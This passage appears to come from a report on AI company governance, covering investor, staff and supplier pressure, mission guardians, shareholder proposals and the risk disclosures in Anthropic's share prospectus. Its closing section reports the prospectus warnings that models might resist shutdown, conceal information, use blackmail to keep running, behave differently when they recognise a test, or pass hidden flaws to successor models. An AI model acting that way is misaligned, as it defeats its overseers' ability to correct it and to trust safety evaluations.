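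### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017) argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that companies should follow their shareholders' wishes, including moral ones, and not just try to raise the share price. They also explained "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to drop social commitments under market pressure.

Suppose a share is worth 100 if a company stays clean and 110 if it pollutes. A bidder who plans to pollute offers 110 a share, and holders who refuse get none of the extra 10. One holder would give up 30 to prevent the pollution, and would refuse the offer if the decision were theirs alone. But there are many shareholders, and this one expects to have only a 0.01 probability of deciding the outcome. In the model, people feel responsible only to the extent that their own choice matters. The holder therefore weighs guilt equivalent to 0.01 × 30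 = 0.3 against a gain of 10, and sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds, even though each of them would have given up 30 to prevent the pollution.

A vote on the policy itself would turn out differently, because a voter affects the money, as well as the harm, only if their vote is decisive:

| Holder's situation | Expected gain from pollution | Expected moral cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
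| Decides alone | 10 | 30 | Clean |
| One of many, offered 110 a share | 10 | 0.3 | Sells to the polluter |
| One of many, voting on the policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | Votes for clean |

Clean companies can gradually become dirty, but the reverse is rare, according to Altiorem's summary of Hart and Zingales's paper, *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*. In the example, a buyer who wanted to clean up a polluting company would pay 110 for each share and end up with one worth 100. For this reason, Hart and Zingales recommended letting shareholders vote on corporate policy.

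Directors may adopt the more profitable policy even before a bidder appears, because they want to keep control or because, like many directors, they believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could protect a company with charter provisions, multi-class shares or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these defences, so hostile bids pose little threat to either company, and any shift towards more profitable policies must come from other pressures.

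### Pressure from staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that the two companies defended themselves against shareholders when the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who also hold large stakes in a company's future profits. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares without taking anything away from the company, but engineers and cloud providers can withhold the labor and computing power it needs to operate.

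Employees and suppliers normally have reason to be cautious, but owning shares can change that. Suppose a risky launch is equally likely to triple a company's value or bankrupt it. An employee paid only a salary might lose their job and would gain little if the value tripled. A colleague with $1 million in shares would either gain $2 million or lose $1 million, an average gain of $500,000. Skilled AI developers can also find new jobs easily, so they would fear bankruptcy less than most workers would.

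*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) makes a similar argument by separating formal from informal control. Mission guardians may hold most of the board seats while other people control the money, computing power or knowledge the company needs. Weiss points out that even guardians who want only what is best for society might give in if they believe letting the company fail would be worse. Outsiders would find such a decision hard to recognise because the guardians would have made it themselves and could sincerely say it served the mission.

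### Funding that arrives in stages

Young companies usually raise money in rounds, so they must keep persuading investors to fund the next stage. OpenAI's net loss in 2024 was 134% of its revenue, according to figures Lévesque cites, so it spent about $2.34 for every dollar it took in. A company losing that much has to care what investors will think in a year's time.

Investor pressure can affect safety disclosure even when investors make no threats. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, Fried and Reiter report, so the new investors received about 7.9% of the company. At the price of its November share offering, the same $30 billion would have bought about 2%. A delayed launch or an alarming test result that lowers the valuation just before a round therefore leaves every existing owner, including founders and staff, with a smaller share. This gives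 them a reason to wait until after the round to publish bad news.

Investors can also negotiate formal rights without taking board seats from the guardians. Under Anthropic's charter in spring 2026, some decisions could require the consent of either one particular investor-elected director or at least 61% of the board. The Trust could choose four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its appointees could not reach that threshold alone. A separate, unpublished agreement listed the decisions covered.

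The best-documented funding condition is SoftBank's at OpenAI, which concerned how the company divided its profits, not how it tested its models. So there is good evidence that investors have changed a developer's structure, but much weaker evidence that they have changed its safety decisions.

### Staff paid in shares

In February 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital agreed to buy shares from OpenAI employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up 176% from $29 billion the year before. (The Harvard Law Review chapter incorrectly gives the increase as nearly 300%.) The board had dismissed Sam Altman between those two valuations. During the crisis, some outside investors withdrew from deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

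Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which is the strongest evidence for the superstakeholder theory, but they may have had motives other than money. The directors had barely explained why they dismissed the chief executive, and employees who trusted him might have wanted him back even if they had owned no stake in the company. The chapter describes its account of the drift at OpenAI as speculative.

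Equity-paid staff have also pushed in the opposite direction. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies organised *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. This is weaker counter-evidence than it may appear, because the slowdown would apply to competitors too, so an employee could sign the letter without wanting their own company to fall behind.

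Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* describes how some current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his warning. Owning shares evidently doesn't keep every employee quiet, but it may still affect who stays, since the people most worried about a company's direction are the most likely to leave.

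The chapter considers tying pay to safety, for example by granting shares over three years and basing the number on the company's safety record. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted toward commercial goals could set easy targets. Research on executive pay tied to environmental and social goals has found that executives nearly always meet them. Some harms would also appear long after the three years ended.

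Another option is to borrow money and pay staff and suppliers in cash. Scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. The conversion into shares would dilute the stakes of owners who had pushed for more profit. Finding enough lenders willing to accept such terms is difficult, especially for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars.

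### Cloud suppliers that are also investors

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, in 2019, gave it privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer its work, according to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*. A substantial part of Microsoft's later investment was probably in credits for its own cloud services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's dismissal in 2023. After he returned, it gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns.

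Weiss doubts that profit caps can restrain investors, partly because an investor that is also a supplier gains from a developer's growth through sales as well as shares. If a cloud company invests $1 billion under a cap and the developer then spends $10 billion on the cloud company's servers, a 30% profit margin earns the supplier $3 billion that does not count towards the cap. Large technology companies may also invest mainly for early access to new models, which a cap does not limit either.

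Weiss adds that a cap could make investors less patient. Owners who gain little when the company's value rises have less reason to give up income now, even for safety work that would raise that value later. OpenAI no longer has a cap, but the argument bears on whether restoring it would solve the problem.

Anthropic's main suppliers of this kind are Google and Amazon, which had together invested about $6 billion by 2024, according to TIME. Having two probably makes Anthropic less vulnerable to either one. A cloud supplier also may not want less safety testing, because it gets paid whether the developer uses its servers to test a model or to sell it, and an accident could hurt its own reputation. But it clearly does want the developer to keep buying more computing power.

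### Computing commitments

A developer can also put itself under pressure by promising to spend money before it has earned it. The news site Anews reported that Anthropic has roughly $895 billion of computing commitments, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due.

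If the remaining $825 billion were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe $82.5 billion a year over ten years or $165 billion a year over five. Revenue at its current level would not cover either amount, but growth could cover both. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier.

Anthropic is not in immediate financial danger. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes whose value rose with the company's. Lévesque gives its operating loss as $1.26 billion, or less than 4% of revenue. The company has large cash reserves from its share offering, and no single customer provides more than 10% of its revenue.

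Still, the commitments make caution more expensive. At $70 billion a year, Anthropic would owe about $1.35 billion a week even if it left the capacity idle during a safety delay. It could use much of that capacity to serve customers or run safety tests, so a delay would cost less than that. Anthropic did postpone its next training run soon after listing, which shows that the commitments do not rule out a pause of several weeks. It would be much harder for the company to pause for a year or more, or to decide not to sell a model that customers wanted.

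This pressure works without demands from anyone outside the company. Once Anthropic has signed large computing contracts, even a trustee who cares only about humanity has to consider what would happen if the company could not pay. The best time for those guarding the mission to protect their freedom may therefore be before the company signs such a contract, though the Trust cannot veto one.

### When guardians do too much

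Most of these arguments predict that mission guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that risk but think people have overlooked the opposite one. Guardians do not answer to investors, and nobody can pay them for success at a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. They might therefore harm both investors and the mission they are supposed to protect, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

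They found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. A mission-driven owner is not enough to create this conflict. For example, a charitable trust controls the chocolate company Hershey, but it needs Hershey's profits to support a school, so its interests largely match those of other shareholders.

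Ben & Jerry's began in Vermont in 1978 and became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power. It would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations, while nine of the eleven board seats would belong to independent directors, who chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand.

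For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The independent directors, then led by Anuradha Mittal, objected to sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's opposition, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly disowned the addition.

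US politicians criticised the decision, and at least half a dozen states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. The company's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, so the dispute explains only part of the fall.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit brought by the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The directors' attempt to end those sales had led to a settlement that made them harder to stop.

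The directors sued Unilever the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative. The two sides soon disagreed about which groups should receive the money. An arbitrator decided in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choices, and the directors sued again that November.

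In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

Fried has worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim, which is fair with respect to sales in Israel. But they also won money for causes they supported, and earlier they may have saved a factory. The ending also fits the usual criticism of guardians quite well, since the owner pushed the directors out. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the move is in dispute and that, for more than four years, everyone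 had treated the directors as unaccountable.

### Does OpenAI fit the pattern?

The attempt to dismiss Altman nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, and Fried and Reiter suggest that it may also have made the company less safe. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and two apparently safety-minded leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually departed to start competing companies.

This reading assumes that the directors were acting, at least partly, to make OpenAI safer. The law firm that investigated the dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust instead, while former directors later testified to safety concerns. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the motive is uncertain but argue that the damage was the same either way. That is true for investors, but if the directors dismissed their chief executive only because they no longer believed him, they did something that ordinary boards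 also do, and the episode is weaker evidence about mission guardians.

The harm to the mission is also uncertain. Sutskever and Murati left well after the crisis, and nobody can know whether they would have stayed without it. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, not to keep its best researchers, so a cautious researcher who starts another laboratory may not set the mission back.

Both cases also support the theory that guardians are too weak. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff, and Ben & Jerry's directors could end a licence but could not stop Unilever from transferring the business. Both boards used a drastic formal power without the practical means to make it effective. Smaller interventions seem to have worked better, including the objection to the Waterbury closure and the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested.

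Two failures are too few to show how often such arrangements fail, and one of them followed two decades without a public breakdown. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's guardians will cause trouble soon. Rivals have caught up, engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, and the Foundation now profits from the company's growth, so they think the guardians may well be tempted to put profit first. They expect the danger of overreach to grow over time, as people with unpredictable priorities become guardians. Anthropic's failsafe is meant to limit that danger.

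### Comparing three structures

Lévesque's study of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute compares the companies' legal structures with their conduct. If structure strongly affected behaviour, the companies should behave differently from one another, and OpenAI should have changed its behaviour when its structure changed.

Lévesque finds instead that all three converge on commercial goals because AI costs so much to develop. Lévesque (2026) announced the study in *Coming Soon* two weeks before its release, and predicted that going public would further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit but would also give campaigners new tools, such as shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of listed companies.

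The comparison is useful, but it covers only three companies, which compete for many of the same customers and researchers. Their similar behaviour might mean that structure has no effect, or that its effect is too small to overcome competition. Alphabet can also pay for much of its AI work out of existing profits, so if it behaves like the other two, dependence on funding rounds cannot be the whole cause.

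Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of money is also too strong, given the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is more defensible to say that none of the structures reliably makes a company give up large profits. Nobody has yet seen a clear case in which one did.

### The case for making money

Developers argue that commercial success helps them make AI safer because revenue pays for safety research and a leading model gives a company more influence over rivals and governments. When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the offering reinforced the company's commitment to responsible development. He also promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

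Weiss gives this argument some support from outside the industry. Protective structures that scare away investors and talented staff could slow useful and responsible innovation, which would harm society. Fried and Reiter similarly doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good if less cautious companies take up the projects they abandon.

Suppose a small laboratory has $1 billion and spends 30% of it on safety, while a large one has $10 billion and spends 10%. The large one spends more than three times as much on safety research, $1 billion compared with $300 million. But it also spends $9 billion on everything else, including more powerful models, while the small one spends $700 million. Whether growth has made the world safer depends on whether the extra research keeps up with the extra danger, and we can't tell that from the dollar amounts.

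Growth may improve safety disclosure in one respect, because only a company with an advanced model can report first-hand what that model does. The argument that growth gives a company more influence is harder to test. It can justify almost any profitable release, because more revenue brings more influence and a company can always say it will use that influence later. Developers could make the argument easier to check by publishing the share of their spending and computing power that goes to safety research each year. Outsiders could then see whether that share falls as revenue grows.

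## What shareholders ask for, and why their proposals fail

Hart and Zingales recommended letting shareholders vote on corporate policy, because shareholders might prefer a less polluting company to a slightly more profitable one. Shareholders of listed US companies can already propose such votes, and in 2025 and 2026 many of their proposals concerned AI, including some at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft sell AI services and have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI.

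### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Most shareholders vote by proxy, filling in a card that tells someone else how to vote for them at the annual meeting. The company sends the card with a document describing each item. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that the SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets a qualifying shareholder make the company include a proposal in these materials, which saves the shareholder the cost of a separate mailing. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.

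Most proposals are "precatory", meaning they only request or recommend something. The board can ignore one even if it wins a majority, though at an ordinary company the directors might then lose votes when they stand for re-election.

The rule lets companies leave out some proposals, such as those about ordinary business. Companies used to ask SEC staff first for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company omitted the proposal. These letters were not binding, but they strongly affected which proposals reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

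### How the SEC withdrew

Companies asked to exclude many more proposals in 2025 than in 2024, possibly because of new staff guidance, according to DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025). In October 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested that companies might be able to exclude precatory (non-binding) proposals altogether as improper under state law. No company tried this in the 2026 season, according to *Rule 14a-8 in the Spotlight* (2026).

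The SEC staff made a bigger change on November 17, when they announced that they would stop responding to most of companies' requests to exclude proposals (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process*, 2025). A company could still get a letter saying that the SEC would "not object", but the staff relied on the company's own legal reasoning. They stopped sending these letters too in August 2026 (Keel, May and Pustulka, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026).

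Amazon planned to exclude at least seven shareholder proposals on AI and other subjects from its 2026 ballot, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* reproduces an omitted proposal for a public report on whether Amazon's AI sales match its own Responsible AI Approach. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* reports that Amazon's lawyer argued for excluding a proposal on the grounds that it repeated earlier ones. A related proposal had won 16.8% of the vote in 2024.

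Five groups responded by urging shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026). Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted for at least three of the four. Other shareholders sued over excluded proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years.

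On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. It argued in its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that Congress never gave it the authority for such a rule. SEC Chairman Atkins has also complained that one person filed about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. A limit on filings per person would address that complaint without ending other shareholders' right to file. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, said the change would let managers "shield themselves from accountability", according to The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*.

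The SEC still has to adopt the change. If it does, and no state law or company rule fills the gap, shareholders will generally have to send out their own materials to win votes. According to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026), Microsoft has agreed to a conservative activist's request to keep the existing eligibility thresholds through 2027.

### What they asked for and how they did

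| Company and year | Request | Share of all votes | Estimated share of outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on gaps in its handling of users' and cloud customers' data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
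| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection assessment of its AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | – | 11.8% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy demand | – | 23.2% |
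| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on how well its human rights checks work, including for AI | Over 26% | – |

The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which uses the counts in the company's filing. The Meta percentages are calculated from the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* leaves out the founders' shares. The Microsoft figure comes from the filers' own statement, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that Microsoft's shareholders will vote on that request again on December 8 and that the board opposes it.

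Alphabet's board mostly replied that the company already did enough. It said the company's existing frameworks covered the data used to train AI, governance based on its AI Principles reduced the misinformation risk, and its sustainability reports already set out its water strategy.

The most prominent campaign supported the request about customers' data. Zevin Asset Management wrote a letter to Alphabet signed by 42 organisations and 14 individuals, who together managed $1.15 trillion. They wanted to know how the company controls what governments do with its cloud and AI services, and whether its contracts let it step in if the risks grow. Alphabet had weakened its AI Principles in 2025 by removing explicit limits on certain weapons and surveillance uses. According to Reuters, the company called a further report "duplicative and an ineffective use of our resources". One of the filers complained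 that Alphabet refused even to meet them.

The $1.15 trillion overstates the campaign's strength. The signatories owned about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company at the $4.4 trillion market value given in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). Norway's fund then announced that it would also back the proposal, but the proposal still won only 6.0% of the vote.

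### The arithmetic of multi-class shares

In 2025, an Alphabet proposal on human rights won an estimated 11.9% of independent votes but 4.5% of all votes. If insiders gave it none, the independent holders' share of the votes cast, s, must satisfy

0.119 × s = 0.045, so s ≈ 0.38.

Insiders therefore cast about 62% of the votes. The estimates in the table define insiders slightly more broadly, as all Class B holders, and assume that they all voted with the board. Class B shares had 8,358 million of the 12,370 million votes cast on each shareholder proposal in 2026, which left at most 32% for everyone else. A proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31.1% of the vote, so by this estimate about 96% of outside votes supported it. Holders of Alphabet's Class C shares, which make up 45% of the company, could not vote.

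The same calculation works for Meta. The proposal on AI data won 503.7 million of 4,968.7 million votes, or 10.1%. Class B shares carried 3,423.1 million votes, nearly all of them Mark Zuckerberg's. If they all went against the proposal, outside support was

503.7 / (4,968.7 − 3,423.1) ≈ 33%.

This is an estimate because Meta does not publish vote results by share class. In 2026, a shareholder proposal asked it to do so. By the same method, about 65% of outside votes supported the proposal, but it received only 20% of the total vote.

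Unequal votes also make it harder to try again. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can leave out a repeat proposal if the latest vote was below 5% after one attempt, 15% after two or 25% after three or more within five years. To reach 15%, a proposal needs about 46% of outside votes at Alphabet and 48% at Meta. The AI data proposals won 12.3% and then 12.2% at Alphabet, and 9.9% and then 10.1% at Meta, so both companies could leave them out in 2027. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the proposal to clear the bar there, but it seems to misstate the rule.)

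### Most outside investors also vote no

Founders' extra votes explain why the equal-voting proposals failed, but not why the AI proposals did. None of the AI proposals in the table won 40% of outside votes, so they would have lost even if every share had carried one vote. At Microsoft, where no founder has extra votes, the human rights proposal got only about a quarter of the vote.

Norway's fund voted against a 2026 proposal asking Amazon to report on data centres and its climate commitments, saying it would not support such a proposal where a company did not appear to have significant gaps in its management or reporting. This test is sensible for most subjects, but it works poorly for dangers that only the company can see, because investors have to look for gaps in what the company has published.

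Politics doesn't seem to explain the results well either. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, and those proposals won more support than any other AI proposal at either company. Two other conservative proposals at Alphabet, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, won about 0.2% each. Misusing data can lead to expensive lawsuits, which may be why more investors supported the data proposals.

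### Which way the pressure runs

In most AI proposals, shareholders ask for more disclosure or oversight. But these proposals are a biased sample of what investors want, because those who favour faster growth rarely need to file one. They can buy shares in faster-growing companies and sell the others.

Some of the proposals for 2027 are about money. SOC Investment Group, one of the groups that campaigned against the Amazon directors, has filed requests at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for reports on the return on their AI spending, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. The Amazon report would cover data centres, the company's own models and its investments in AI laboratories, and would state how much future revenue Amazon would need to match its returns over the past ten years.

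SOC Investment Group points out that Amazon's capital spending will reach about $220 billion in 2026, and that Amazon's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter spending exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42 billion over the previous twelve months.

The effect of such a report on safety is hard to predict. Investors who saw poor returns might demand less spending, which would probably slow the development of more powerful models. They might instead demand that the models earn money sooner, which would make safety testing look like a cost that brings in no revenue. Amazon could pass that pressure on to Anthropic, in which it is a large investor.

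None of the AI proposals in the table was about a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of human control over AI. SOC notes that AI laboratories acknowledge "perhaps existential" risks, yet its 2027 proposals concern financial returns. The closest was probably the request, quoted in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, for Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI. It covered AI risks to the human rights of users and other people and won 3.7% of the vote.

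The externality problem may explain part of this, since a shareholder in one developer would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. But a fund that owns shares across the whole economy would also lose money on its other holdings, so it has a financial reason to ask about catastrophic risk. Such funds have many more votes than the small religious and campaigning investors who file most of the proposals.

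### Whether a losing proposal can still work

Vote counts alone understate what proposals achieve, because companies sometimes make concessions before a vote in exchange for the filer withdrawing the proposal. The SEC argues that Rule 14a-8 increases shareholders' bargaining power in this way.

There is little evidence that the AI proposals achieved anything, though. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits only one of the meeting's ten proposals with possibly influencing the company. Alphabet created its risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. The timing does not show that shareholder pressure led Alphabet to create the committee, which met only once that year. Creating a committee is also different from disclosing information. Shareholders voted on requests for reports on AI data in both 2025 and 2026, and the boards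 of Alphabet and Meta still opposed them the second time.

### What SpaceX's shareholders can do

SpaceX's public shareholders have less power than Alphabet's or Meta's. Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes, so he decides every board seat, and a proposal he opposed could win at most about 15%. To be resubmitted after a first attempt, such a proposal would need 5% of the vote, or a third of the votes Musk doesn't hold. After a second attempt it would need practically all of those votes, and after a third it would need 25% of the total, which it could not reach.

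People who bought shares in the June 2026 offering also cannot file a proposal before June 2027, because Rule 14a-8 requires them to have held the stock for at least a year. For the same reason, buyers in Anthropic's offering, whose Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, cannot file until November 2027.

If the SEC abolishes the rule, Texas law will matter more for SpaceX. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies based there accept proposals only from shareholders who hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. A large pension fund could easily meet the $1 million threshold, but most individuals could not.

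Shareholders can still sell their shares or complain to the SEC. SOC wrote to the agency in May 2026 about SpaceX's accounting and in June about the disclosures in the company's share offering. It also publicly urged investors to be cautious about buying the shares. The letters were mainly about protecting investors' money, but Musk cannot use his votes to block a complaint about missing information, because it doesn't need majority support.

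## What a share prospectus reveals about AI risk

Shareholders who ask an AI developer for a report on its risks usually lose the vote. People buying newly issued shares are in a stronger position, because the company must describe its risks before it sells to them, and they can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026, 23 days before it priced its shares. Risks take up 93 of the statement's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

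### Why lawyers list every risk

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the company had to include. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. More than 20 banks worked on Anthropic's offering, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, which gave many people outside the company a reason to question what it wrote about its models.

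Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had left out a serious safety failure that the company knew about, and the share price fell to $60 when the news came out. Someone who had paid the offering price of $83 could claim up to $23 a share. Claims on all 980 million shares in the offering could total about $22.5 billion. Buyers who paid more on the stock exchange could claim only for the fall below $83. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50. Someone who bought at that price would lose $51.50 a share but could claim only $23.

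Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which gets harder once older shares reach the market. The Tech Portal reported that existing holders could sell about 3.6 billion Anthropic shares before the main lock-up dates, some of them from the first day.

An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing compared with billions of dollars in damages. Investors have little basis to claim that a company hid a danger it described to them, and courts have dismissed claims over failed forecasts where the company had given specific warnings. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

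SEC staff can ask for changes to a filing, but they do not vouch for it. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is adequate or accurate. Accountants audit the company's financial statements, but not its statements about how its models behave.

### What matters to an investor

The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material to a reasonable investor depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

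Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. An investor who paid $83 a share would lose less than one cent a share on average, and a lawyer might well consider that too small to mention in a prospectus. But in a world of 8 billion people, the same chance means 800,000 expected deaths.

Some people at Anthropic think the danger is far greater. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A 10% chance of losing everything would lower the value of a share by $8.30, which would matter to any investor, but knowing about it would hardly help anyone decide what to buy because every other investment would become worthless too. Mowshowitz made this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform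 identically if everyone died.

Before the filing, an article on The State of AI argued that lawyers could see a warning of human extinction either as the most material risk factor ever filed or as a category error. It predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputational damage and legal liability.

### What Anthropic told investors

That prediction was mostly right. Anthropic discussed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI that people misuse or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy. But most of the warnings quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Mint, end with harm to Anthropic. For example, if its models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, regulators might intervene and its business might suffer. Anthropic added that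 a serious incident at any other developer could also hurt it by provoking a public backlash and sweeping new rules. Its investors therefore also have a financial reason to care about safety at OpenAI and xAI.

Anthropic warned that models might "resist shutdown", conceal information, or use something like blackmail to keep themselves running. It also said in a September draft, described by Hindustan Times, that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently with customers, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The company added that new abilities may go unnoticed until after a model's release.

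Other warnings were about the company's own mistakes. Anthropic makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee to get them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Attackers may get around the automated filters meant to catch misuse, or someone may switch the filters off by accident. How thoroughly Anthropic verifies its customers depends on how they access its models.

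Anthropic also conceded that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Because of limited liability, victims could then recover no more than the company's remaining assets. Insurers press factories to operate safely by charging more to those with poor safety records, but AI developers may escape that pressure if insurers cannot price the risk.

The filing also shows why it is hard for Anthropic to slow down. New models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue, and the company described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent" to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But Anthropic also listed this process as a danger, because one model could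 pass hard-to-detect flaws on to the next.

### What was new, and what was missing

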